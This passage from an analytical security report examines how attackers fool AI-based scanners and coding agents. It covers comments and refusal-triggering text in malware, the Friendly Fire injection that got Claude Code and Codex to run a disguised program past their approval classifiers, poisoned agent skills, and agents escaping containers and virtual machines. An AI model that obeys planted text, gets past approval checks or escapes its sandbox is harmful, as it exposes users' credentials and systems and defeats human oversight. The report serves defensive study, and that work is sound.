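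A few comments lowered detection more than many did. Adding up to 20 comments reduced one model's detection rate from 90 to 67 percent, but adding a thousand or more made several models more likely to flag a script. The models detected 99 percent of the scripts when comments made up over a quarter of the file. When comments made up less than 1 percent, average detection was 53 percent, down from 67 percent for scripts without comments.

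File size probably explains part of the drop in detection below 1 percent, the range Cloudflare calls the "bypass zone". Twenty comments can make up less than 1 percent of a file only if the file is fairly large, and the models did badly on large files. They detected nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12 to 18 percent of those over 3 megabytes, with or without comments. Burying the malicious lines in a large amount of harmless library code was far more effective than telling the model that those lines were safe.

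### Text that makes a model refuse

In 2026 some malware authors switched from asking for a favourable verdict to trying to prevent any verdict. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a version of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through npm packages. This version began with text resembling secret weapons documents. The text was meant to trigger the safety filters that many AI services use to block an answer when the input or output seems dangerous.

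Cohen, of the software company JFrog, gave the file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Every Claude setup blocked the analysis, as did Google's Gemini when a program called it directly. Gemini's chatbot, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen all identified the malware. In some blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the malicious code when the filter deleted its answer, so a more capable model would not have helped. The most important factor is how the defender's software treats a missing answer, because the malware passes if the software counts a refusal as "nothing found".

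Groups aligned with governments use this approach too. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, put a request for help with building a nuclear weapon into a script it used against a target in Ukraine. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program that SentinelOne's researchers attribute with high confidence to a North Korea-aligned activity cluster. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired logins, full disks and other faults, apparently to make an AI agent conclude that its session is failing and give up. SentinelLABS does not report whether this works.

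None of these firms names a defender whose AI analyst was fooled by the planted text. The evidence that such text can work comes from their tests. Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35 percent of runs. That is a poor rate for an attacker who depends on it, but adding a comment takes almost no effort, and the malware runs just as well if the model ignores the comment.

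Fetterman also argues that defenders can always detect the technique, because a model can only follow text that is readable. That holds for sentences that openly address an AI, but a sentence that looks like ordinary documentation is just as readable and contains nothing obvious for a scanner to flag.

### Friendly Fire

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, demonstrated this on 8 July 2026 with an attack it called Friendly Fire. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now tested the attack on two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5).

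Researchers added a disguised malicious program to a copy of geopy, a common programming library for looking up map coordinates, along with text that made running the program look like a normal part of a security check. They then asked each agent, in one short sentence, to test the library's security. The agents read the text and ran the program without asking the user first. A program run this way can generally do whatever the agent's user account can do, such as read saved keys.

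Claude Code and Codex can ask the user to approve their commands. The attack required a more automatic setting, called auto mode in Claude Code and auto-review in Codex, where a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) handles most of these approvals. At the time, users had to turn these settings on, according to The Hacker News. The attack got past both the agent's own judgement and the classifier. The classifier's failure makes sense, because running a security check is close to what the user had asked for, while a command to send passwords to a stranger would have stood out much more.

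Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the planted text for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to geopy, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program was not what it appeared to be, but both ran it anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injections, neither found one.

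AI Now says that it repeated the attacks "numerous times, with success", but gives no success rate, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. AI Now also stopped once the program ran and did not try to escape from a sandbox or reach other machines. The Hacker News knew of no criminal use when it reported the finding.

AI Now informed both companies, although neither's disclosure policy covers this kind of attack. Neither company had answered questions from the trade publication ITPro when it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*.

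### Anthropic's tests of auto mode

A month later Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) does not mention Friendly Fire, but it includes a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in auto-review. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying, shortly before, that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

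Sonnet 5 ran AI Now's program in July but resisted all 720 attempts in the test Anthropic commissioned. Trajectory Labs used a slightly later version of Claude Code, so Anthropic may have fixed something in between, but the results more likely differ because the attacks were different. Those in the commissioned test tried to make the agent depart from the user's instructions, for instance to commit fraud or leak data, whereas AI Now's text suggested a way to carry out those instructions. The perfect score therefore does not show that Sonnet 5 would resist attacks like AI Now's.

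The commissioned test also provides little evidence of how well the classifier works. With every approval check switched off, only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The safety company Apollo Research ran a harder test. It took records of real coding sessions and inserted attacks designed to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 12 percent of these attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it.

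People may not be a better check. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects. AI Now also doubts that tired users would catch its attack. Anthropic concludes that the classifier should handle approvals, but AI Now recommends that no agent able to run code or reach sensitive systems read untrusted material. It also urges governments to reconsider their push for AI-based defence.

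Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI takes a narrower view in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. Mahammadli agrees that better training will not remove the problem, but blames setups in which a single process, guarded only by a classifier, reads untrusted material, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems. AI Now's experiment supports this view well, since every configuration it tested could both read the planted text and run the program.

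### The reviewer that refused

Sonnet 4.6 had already faced a prompt injection from a real attacker. In February 2026 hackerbot-claw, the account that attacked Trivy, also targeted the software project ambient-code, where Claude Code automatically reviewed proposed changes. Claude Code normally follows the standing instructions it reads from a file in each project. According to Sharma, the attacker proposed a change that replaced this file's contents with orders to deface the project's front page, save the defaced version and post a false approval.

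The reviewer called the file an attack, did not follow its instructions and advised the maintainers to reject the proposal. The attacker tried again with a version written to look like the project's review policy. Claude recognised that as an attack too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents. Sharma's firm sells protection for build pipelines, so it has an interest in dramatic stories of AI attacking AI, but its account rests on the reviewer's published comments and a stored record of the reviewer's reasoning.

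The same model refused hackerbot-claw's orders but ran AI Now's program. The most plausible reason is again what each asked it to do. Defacing a front page is not part of a review, so hackerbot-claw's orders conflicted with the task, but a reviewer might well run a project's security check. AI Now acknowledges that Claude Code also stopped a crude injection in which the maintainer of another project, jqwik, told coding agents to delete its tests. The model's refusals are much less useful against attackers who make routine requests than against those who make outrageous ones.

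As a second protection, the maintainers of ambient-code had limited the reviewer's commands. The reviewer could read proposals and post comments but not change files, so if it had followed the orders, it could have posted the false approval but not defaced the front page. The project's other settings were riskier, because any GitHub user could start a review and the job that ran it held credentials for changing the project's code.

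### Whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection

In an essay, David C doubts that developers will ever stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection. The essay calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises buyers to distrust any product that promises to stop the attack. It recommends reducing both the chance of an injection and the harm it can do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

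This is a judgement about how today's models work, not a proof, and a future design might separate orders from evidence inside the model. But current results fit it. Filters and training have made blunt orders nearly useless against many models, and attackers have moved on to false authority, imitated formats, refusals and plausible documentation. Filters for known phrases are especially weak because attackers can reword a sentence in endless ways.

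Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads a script. This works better because it doesn't depend on recognising the wording, and it would have removed FRUITSHELL's message. But the messages in Skynet and the npm package were in the program's data, which a comment filter would miss, and AI Now put its text in documentation that a reviewer may need to read.

### Separating the reader from the actor

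David C describes a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model that reads a stranger's email should have only tools that the company would let the stranger use directly. The rule limits the damage even if nobody recognises the injection.

One approach divides the work between a reader model, which sees the hostile material but has no tools, and an actor model, which has tools but sees only the reader's result. David C names a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. In the paper's design, a model writes a plan from the user's request alone, before anything untrusted reaches the system. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks which values came from untrusted sources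 and blocks uses that the rules forbid.

This separation prevents the planted text from determining which command runs. AI Now's text could have led a model reading it to conclude that a certain program was useful, but that model couldn't have run the program. The separation also makes the agent less flexible. An investigator often chooses the next step based on the last piece of evidence, and an agent that fixes its plan in advance can't do that.

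An injection could also reach the actor indirectly, by leading the reader to recommend the program in its report. Restricting the reader's output to fixed choices, such as "harmless", "suspicious" and "malicious", prevents this because none of the attacker's wording gets through, but the reader can still choose wrongly. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, a model that could only pick from a list still labelled a third of the attacks harmless when they included text with false authority.

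The list also needs an option for a failed analysis. Some of Cloudflare's models returned garbled text or a refusal when a script contained a thousand or more comments. Cohen recommends sending such files to another kind of scanner, a sandbox or a person, and treating any text meant to manipulate an analyser as suspicious in itself. Conventional rules would have caught the Shai-Hulud file without any model, since it ran a large disguised block of code as soon as someone installed the package.

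Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model must cite the log fields that support a "harmless" label, and that it should not recommend inaction unless software can check the evidence. Fixed choices also remove much of the reason for using a language model, its ability to explain in plain English what a file does. A team can keep the explanation for human readers, but planted text may have distorted it. Without defenses, text in the imitated format distorted nearly all the summaries of entries that contained it.

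### Reviews without credentials

Some reviews have to run the code they examine, so the language model reading it sometimes needs tools. Those reviews can run in a sandbox that holds no passwords or keys and can't connect to the company's other systems. AI Now's program would still have run there, but it could have stolen little. The same measure applies to Trivy and CodeRabbit, and it works whether or not a language model made the mistake.

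The need for it extends beyond AI Now's attack. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at the Black Hat security conference showed how to steal credentials through Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI in automated workflows. All three makers released mitigations, and Google changed which material its agent trusts when no person is present.

AI Now objects that sandboxes have flaws too, including two that came to light in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. This is a good reason not to rely on a sandbox alone, but with one in place, an attacker would need a working escape as well as a successful injection. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox also doesn't protect the model's verdict. A model misled by planted text can still approve a malicious library, and developers may then install it on machines that hold credentials.

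The sandbox is rarely empty, because a reviewing agent usually needs a key to the service that runs its language model. At ambient-code, that key was available to the job that checked out the attacker's files. A company can keep the key out of the sandbox by having a program outside it add the key to each request.

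## What a clean result proves, and what an automatic response can do

People install software that a scanner has passed, and other tools delete or block what it has flagged. The fifth trust assumption, that people and tools can act on a verdict, fails if the security tool misses an attack or raises a false alarm. It also fails if the verdict is correct but what the tool checked changes before anyone uses it.

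### The AIR test

Developers extend AI agents with skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks, sometimes with scripts. An agent that loads a skill gives its instructions roughly as much authority as a request from the user. Online marketplaces distribute skills, and several companies offer scanners that look for malicious ones.

In June 2026 the security firm AIR published a test of these scanners. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill that claimed to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR got it accepted into a popular GitHub collection and advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. The skill told agents to follow the setup instructions on a website that AIR controlled. At first the link led to Stitch's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, passed the skill. Once enough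 people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

The scanners' verdict was arguably correct for the files they received, which contained nothing harmful. The mistake was to treat that verdict as covering a web page that they had not scanned and that AIR could rewrite at any time.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the number to AIR, and nobody else has confirmed it. AIR was about to launch a marketplace for managed skills, so it gains if people distrust the existing ones. Its claim that it could have taken full control of every agent goes further than its test, because the test script only sent an email address. A script that stole passwords might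 have set off endpoint protection or made some agents refuse, and an agent in a good sandbox would have had little for it to steal.

Real attackers have used the same weakness. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, had not blocked. One gave financial advice and fetched its recommendations from the author's server, so the author could change them after publication without editing the skill. Two others installed programs that steal data from Macs. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

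### The gap between check and use

Security researchers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use". Defender's ShieldBreak flaw was another example, because the file path led somewhere else by the time Defender acted on it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how the reverse can also happen in AI agents, when an agent checks a file or web page and then acts on its old copy after the original has changed. The survey found only two papers on this problem, one of which showed that it was common in ten open-source agents that operate web browsers.

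The other paper, *Mind the Gap* (2025), suggests rewriting the user's request so that the agent checks again immediately before it acts, or checks and acts in a single step. This shortens the gap between the check and the action but doesn't close it. For files, pinning the fingerprint of what the scanner examined closes the gap. Pinning is harder for web pages, because a pinned page would stop working if its owner fixed even a typo.

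Marketplaces can close part of the gap by storing the skills themselves. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports 121 skills on two marketplaces that only linked to GitHub, where the original owners had abandoned the projects. The most popular had 2,032 downloads. A stranger could have registered the old account names and supplied different skills under them. The researchers reserved the names to prevent this and advised the marketplaces to distribute skills directly, as ClawHub does.

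### How well the scanners perform

Scanners also miss malicious skills that they can read in full. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes getting malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on another marketplace, skills.sh. Three of its four skills took less than an hour to devise. These results are strong evidence that a determined attacker can beat these scanners, but they don't show how many ordinary malicious skills the scanners catch.

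*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for three scanners on 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, and also introduces a system that runs each skill in a sandbox. The table also includes the results that *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports for SkillFortify, the scanner it introduces.

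| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA), without language model | Wang and colleagues | 0% | 0.6% |
| Cisco, serious alerts only | Wang and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | Wang and colleagues | 25% | 50% |
| SkillFortify | Bhardwaj, its maker | 93% | 0% |
| Cisco, default settings | Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% |
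| Cisco, with language model | Truong-Le and colleagues | 85% | 67% |
| Sandbox, rules and language model | Truong-Le and colleagues, its makers | 85% | 8% |

Cisco's scanner missed nearly every malicious skill in one test. In the other, it caught almost all of them but also rejected more than half of the harmless skills. The low detection rates partly reflect the settings, because Wang and colleagues counted only the Cisco scanner's high and critical alerts and gave all three scanners just the main instruction text, without the scripts that may come with a skill. The two tests also used different collections of skills. Even so, neither result would justify blocking skills automatically.

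SkillFortify's results differ for another reason. Its maker, Bhardwaj, tested for false alarms on 270 harmless skills generated for the purpose, and acknowledges that real skills, which routinely run programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

Running the skills in a sandbox seems to help. Truong-Le and colleagues' system caught 85 percent, the same as Cisco's scanner with a language model, but flagged only five harmless skills instead of 40. The two systems differ in more than the sandbox, so this comparison alone can't show why one did better. But when the researchers added one kind of evidence at a time to their system, sandbox results improved it the most.

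A better language model may help too. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that its own scanner, run with the strongest models, scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a measure combining missed attacks and false alarms. The scanner's developers also wrote the benchmark. *SkillSentry* (2026), which presents a competing tool, found that other scanners based on language models or agents flagged 43 to 54 percent of harmless skills on the same benchmark.

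Using several scanners does not settle whether a skill is safe, because they rarely agree. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), from OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. Of the skills that were flagged, 81.9 percent were flagged by only one scanner. The researchers explain that the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, while SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged 14. ClawHub's judgement was also automated, so these numbers don't show which scanner was right.

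Scanners of AI model files have similar gaps. Some file formats can contain code that runs when a user loads the model. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 public models under observation and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Four existing scanners caught 29, 56, 80 and 93 percent of them. These rates may be too high, because the 41 include only files that Ali and Case's own tool detected.

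Scanners may also raise no alarm because none of them could interpret the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes malicious test files, in a less common format, that the researchers uploaded to Hugging Face. One scanner labelled them "not a pickle" (pickle is a common model format), another "not a model", and a general antivirus scanner reported "No issue".

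### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better scanner can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, 10 of them hostile, and its scanner catches 99 percent of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. The scanner would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and about 10 real ones.

| Events per day | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
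|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The tool raises about 1,010 alarms, and only about 10 of them, or 1 percent, are real. Catching every attack would hardly change this share. For half the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one per 100,000 harmless events.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about tools that watch networks for intruders, and concluded that their limiting factor is the false alarm rate. The fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring the base rate, which here is how often attacks occur. Lecture slides from UBC (2012) give Axelsson's example of a million records a day, one or two intrusions and a single security officer to deal with the alarms.

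The same arithmetic applies to the table of skill scanners. More than half of Truong-Le and colleagues' test skills were malicious, and 93 percent of their system's alarms were correct. In a marketplace of 10,000 skills where only 1 percent were malicious, the same system would flag 85 of the 100 malicious skills and about 825 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be correct.

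Holzbauer and colleagues found signs of this in practice. ClawHub's reports classed up to 46.8 percent of its skills as malicious. The researchers took 2,887 cases from other sources that two scanners had both flagged, and used a language model to compare each skill with the GitHub project around it. Only 15 still looked suspicious. Two people reviewed 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all harmless. These results suggest that most of the alarms were false, but they don't prove that the other 2,872 cases were safe, since an attacker can build a respectable-looking project around a malicious skill.

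The example also shows how little a clean result may add. Before the scan, one event in 100,000 was hostile. Among events that raised no alarm, about one in 10 million is. That is a real improvement, but nearly all the clean results would have been correct anyway because attacks are so rare. The improvement also assumes that the tool catches 99 percent of the attacks it meets in practice. Ali and Case point out that attackers can test a malicious model against public scanners before they upload it. If they upload only versions that pass, a clean result from those scanners is almost no evidence that their files are safe.

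### Cheap noise

An attacker can make the alarms even less useful by triggering false ones. Suppose someone sends the same company 9,000 extra requests a day that are harmless but look enough like attacks that each one triggers an alarm. The tool still catches 99 percent of the real attacks, but it now raises about 10,010 alarms a day, and only one in a thousand comes from a real attack.

If the company's analysts have time to check 200 randomly chosen alarms a day, the noise would reduce the real attacks they find from about two a day to about one every five days.

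Analysts can group similar alarms instead of choosing at random which ones to check, so 9,000 copies of one request might take no longer to check than a single alarm. The attacker then has to vary the requests, which is more work. The company could also make the tool less sensitive, but this may let the real attack through. Automatically blocking the sources of the requests is risky if they share network addresses with customers, because the attacker could then choose which customers the company cuts off.

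### Automatic deletion turned against the owner

Noise mainly wastes analysts' time, but when endpoint protection automatically deletes files it flags as malicious, an attacker who can influence the verdict or the deletion can destroy data.

SafeBreach (2022), which sells simulated attacks for testing defences, reported that six of the 11 security products it tested could be made to delete the wrong files. An attacker with only an ordinary user's rights could make a product delete system files, which might stop the computer from starting. As with ShieldBreak, the products correctly identified a malicious file but then deleted something else. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerabilities Allow Researcher to Turn Security Products Into Wipers* notes that in Microsoft's products the attack could delete only whole folders.

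The researcher, Or Yair, reported the problem to the makers in July and August 2022 and published the findings in December. By then Microsoft, Trend Micro and the maker of Avast and AVG had released fixes. SafeBreach's list of fixes does not include one from SentinelOne, whose product was also affected.

The next year, *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish* (Bar and Cohen, 2023) described how to cause deletions through false alarms. Antivirus software recognises some malware by signatures, short sequences of bytes typical of it. The two SafeBreach researchers got such a sequence into ordinary logs and databases, and Microsoft Defender and a Kaspersky product then deleted the files as malware. Both products deleted the files they had flagged, but had flagged them wrongly. The attack did not work on three products that detect malware with machine learning,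 from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne.

Bar and Cohen say the attack needed no login, whereas Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss* says criminals first need access to the files or databases. An example in TechRadar's *Windows Defender could be tricked into deleting databases* may explain the difference. Someone who registers on a website adds a record to its database, and that may be all the access an attacker needs.

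Microsoft released a fix in April 2023 that stopped the remote deletion of databases but not all the other variants of the attack. It rated the remaining variants as moderate and said it might fix them later. Kaspersky released no patch but said it planned improvements. When the researchers presented the work again in April 2024, Techzine reported that attacks were still possible after the patches.

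A maker can fix the 2022 flaw by ensuring that its product deletes exactly the file it examined. The false alarms are harder to fix, because the product is meant to delete files that match a signature. A company can exclude its databases from scanning, but malware could then hide among the excluded files. It is usually better to keep scanning them and have the product alert a person instead of deleting anything. Quarantining files is less destructive than deleting them, but it can still stop a database from working. SafeBreach also found in 2022 that an attacker could get the quarantine folder deleted.

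### Acting at once or waiting for a person

Waiting is also risky. One of the malicious models that Ali and Case found would have given an attacker remote control of the user's computer. It had been on Hugging Face undetected for three days, and people had downloaded it 108 times. In OpenAI's July incident, agents had Hugging Face's credentials within half an hour, so a person who took an hour to approve a response would have been too late.

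Let p be the share of alarms that are real, L the loss that a company avoids by acting at once on a real alarm, and C the cost of acting on a false one. An automatic response is worthwhile on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

In the example, p is about 1 percent, so L has to be about 100 times C. The attacker's noise raises that to about 1,000 times C. Disconnecting a laptop for half an hour could meet the first condition, since it interrupts one employee's work and could keep an intruder away from the company's servers. Deleting a production database on a false alarm could do more damage than most of the intrusions it would prevent.

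The calculation assumes that a person would decide correctly, but people often don't. The testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused dangerous commands, and OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after an alert. Analysts who see a hundred false alarms for every real one are likely to pay less attention to each alarm. Human approval therefore helps most when it is reserved for a small number of serious decisions.

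*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal costs too much but ignoring signals makes the detection system useless. It proposes rules that let the defender wait before responding. Another compromise is for the tool to take reversible steps immediately, such as disconnecting a computer or suspending a credential, and leave irreversible ones, such as wiping the computer, to an analyst. A limit on automatic actions, such as ten disconnected computers an hour, would keep an attacker from shutting down a whole company with false alarms, but it would also slow the response to a real attack that spreads quickly.

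Choosing a response is easier before anyone depends on the file. Ali and Case's tool took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, so a platform could hold each new upload until the check finishes, with little delay for harmless publishers. Blocking everything unfamiliar would disrupt them more. PickleBall, a tool Ali and Case cite, lets a model file use only the functions it is expected to need. It blocked the malicious files in its test but refused to load 20 percent of the harmless ones.

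A second automated check can screen flagged uploads before a person reviews them. Holzbauer and colleagues compared each flagged skill with its surrounding project, at a cost of about one cent per skill. Such a check could leave reviewers with far fewer cases, but a marketplace that released every skill it cleared would again be acting on an automatic verdict.

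## What autonomous agents change

AI agents took part in several of the failures described so far, but people could have caused nearly all of them. If agents make security tools riskier to rely on, it must be because they attack more cheaply, more persistently or faster than people do. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents find and exploit flaws cheaply.
2. They try many routes without tiring.
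3. Outsiders can easily reach security tools and gain a lot by breaking into them.
4. Defenders repair flaws more slowly than agents find them.

The risk to defensive automation therefore rises, but this conclusion also depends on attackers having agents about as good as those in the AI companies' own tests.

### The cost of an exploit

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI used agents to search the Linux kernel for flaws that would let an ordinary user become root. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), some agents first picked out security-relevant code that an ordinary user's programs can reach and looked for possible flaws in it. Others then tried to trigger each flaw in a sandbox, wrote exploits (working attack programs) and drafted patches.

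The agents found 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them. They wrote 948 exploits that gave root access and 291 that leaked information. The model fees came to $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per root exploit. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* calls the process autonomous, but people checked every exploit and patch at the end, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian news report. The model fees do not include these reviewers' pay.

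OpenNET compares this with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for one such exploit. The saving was much smaller against a well-defended system. Only 21 of the root exploits worked on the hardened version of Linux that Google uses in its contest, kernelCTF. Dividing the whole cost by 21 gives about $58,000 each, within the range of the contest prizes. Still, this one run produced nearly as many working exploits as the 26 that contestants had demonstrated at kernelCTF in 2026. Agents that worked on the hardened system from the start would probably do better.

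Like most of the year's Defender flaws, all 948 exploits help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine.

### Flaws in a shared kernel

Sandboxes exist to run untrusted code. If the sandbox is a container, one flaw in the kernel it shares with the host can let that code escape.

Copy Fail is a Linux flaw that an AI system from Theori found in about an hour from a single prompt. The security company Bugcrowd ranked server clusters shared between customers, shared build machines, and sandboxes that run code for AI systems as the most at risk from it. Systems that don't share a host kernel, such as Firecracker's microVMs, were not affected. A flaw of this kind should also do little harm to GitHub's own build machines, because each job runs on a separate machine where it already has administrator rights.

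OpenAI's agents used a kernel flaw to escape a container during the July incident. SecurityWeek reports that the agents noticed the recently published flaw in their machine's kernel, downloaded the public exploit and adapted it. This gave them root access to the machine, and from there they moved into connected systems.

Virtual machines are a stronger barrier, but agents have found flaws in them too. During the October run, one agent's attempts to exploit a kernel flaw kept crashing. It traced the crashes to QEMU, the program that imitated the test computer and isolated it from the real one, and the agents then wrote an exploit for QEMU. The agents were not searching QEMU for flaws, so the one they found there can't be fairly compared with the 948 they found in the kernel. Anthropic had earlier reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview combined four flaws to escape both a web browser's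 sandbox and the operating system's.

### Who has capable agents

OpenAI ran its search with a model it had not yet released. The research group Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download trail the best ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). If that gap holds, a downloadable model could match OpenAI's October model by about April or May 2027, or somewhat later, since OpenAI's model was ahead of those on sale. The date matters because a company can block a customer who misuses a hosted model, but it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

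Unit 42 examined the set-up of an attacker who had removed the local permission checks from four AI coding tools. The attacker used Claude Code and Codex through another company's service, which made the activity harder to trace, and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen directly. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as saying that the group behind that exploit had planned to attack many targets quickly. Hultquist explained that extortionists have to keep changing targets, so they find it hard to use a zero-day quietly for long.

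### MONAI Label and Cairn

The best-documented zero-day found by an attacker's agents is in MONAI Label, a server that research teams use to label medical scans. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon's investigation began on 10 September 2026 with a control panel that the attacker had left on the internet without a password. The panel belonged to Cairn, an open-source framework that coordinates several AI agents toward a goal. The panel contained the operator's instructions and a history of the agents' actions.

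The operator had given the agents addresses at universities in East Asia and asked them to get access that would let them run commands. The agents chose the methods, which failed for nearly a day. At one university, they took 148 actions over 16 hours against a database server that required no login and other services nearby. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents next collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, research papers and other public pages, then spent over six hours trying more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, none of which worked.

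The agents then found that one target ran MONAI Label. Its upload function did not check where it was saving files, so an outsider could write files outside the intended folder. The agents went from mapping the program's interface to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was new, because it found no earlier fix, report or advisory, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026).

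The agents did not take over the server in the 11 minutes that made headlines. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that they gained root in a separate session. In a later session, the operator gave them a connection into a second university's network and told them to attack other machines there. Amazon believes the attacker had broken into that network through the same flaw but has not confirmed it. Amazon links the campaign to China with moderate confidence, based on the language of the prompts, the time settings and the choice of targets, but does not name a group or government.

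The flaw was a familiar kind, and the program that contained it requires no login by default and was last released in 2024. An expert could probably have found the flaw quickly too, but few would have spent the time on a little-known research tool. Agents can examine such programs without taking up much of an expert's time. The same may apply to the rarely used file parsers inside a malware scanner.

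Zorz counts Amazon as the fourth security company in about two months to document Cairn in attacks. Attackers therefore don't have to build their own framework. But the four reports are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. Amazon's evidence came from an operator who carelessly left the panel open, and more careful operators would be harder to find.

### What persistence is worth

If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

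1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 1 percent after ten attempts and 63 percent after 1,000. A person would probably give up long before the thousandth attempt, but an agent can continue for as long as someone pays to run it.

Attempts on one target are rarely independent, however, because they tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose one company in a hundred has a weakness that an agent finds with a 10 percent chance per attempt, and the other 99 have none. A single attempt on a random company succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. But 1,000 attempts on one random company have only about a 1 percent chance of producing any success, since there is usually nothing to find. In OpenAI's hacking test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model despite many attempts, and some of those tasks may be impossible.

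Persistence is worth more if the attacker can change targets. An attacker who made fifty attempts on each of 100 such companies would have about a 63 percent chance of getting into at least one. This favours criminals who will accept any victim over spies who want to get into one particular ministry. If all the companies use the same scanner, the targets aren't independent, and a flaw in it could expose all of them, as with Barracuda's gateways.

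Detection also limits what persistence can achieve. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, and each failure has a 1 percent chance of getting the attacker shut out for good. The attacker's overall chance of success is then at most about 9 percent, however many attempts they are willing to make. This assumes the block works, and an agent that can switch to another network address may be able to carry on.

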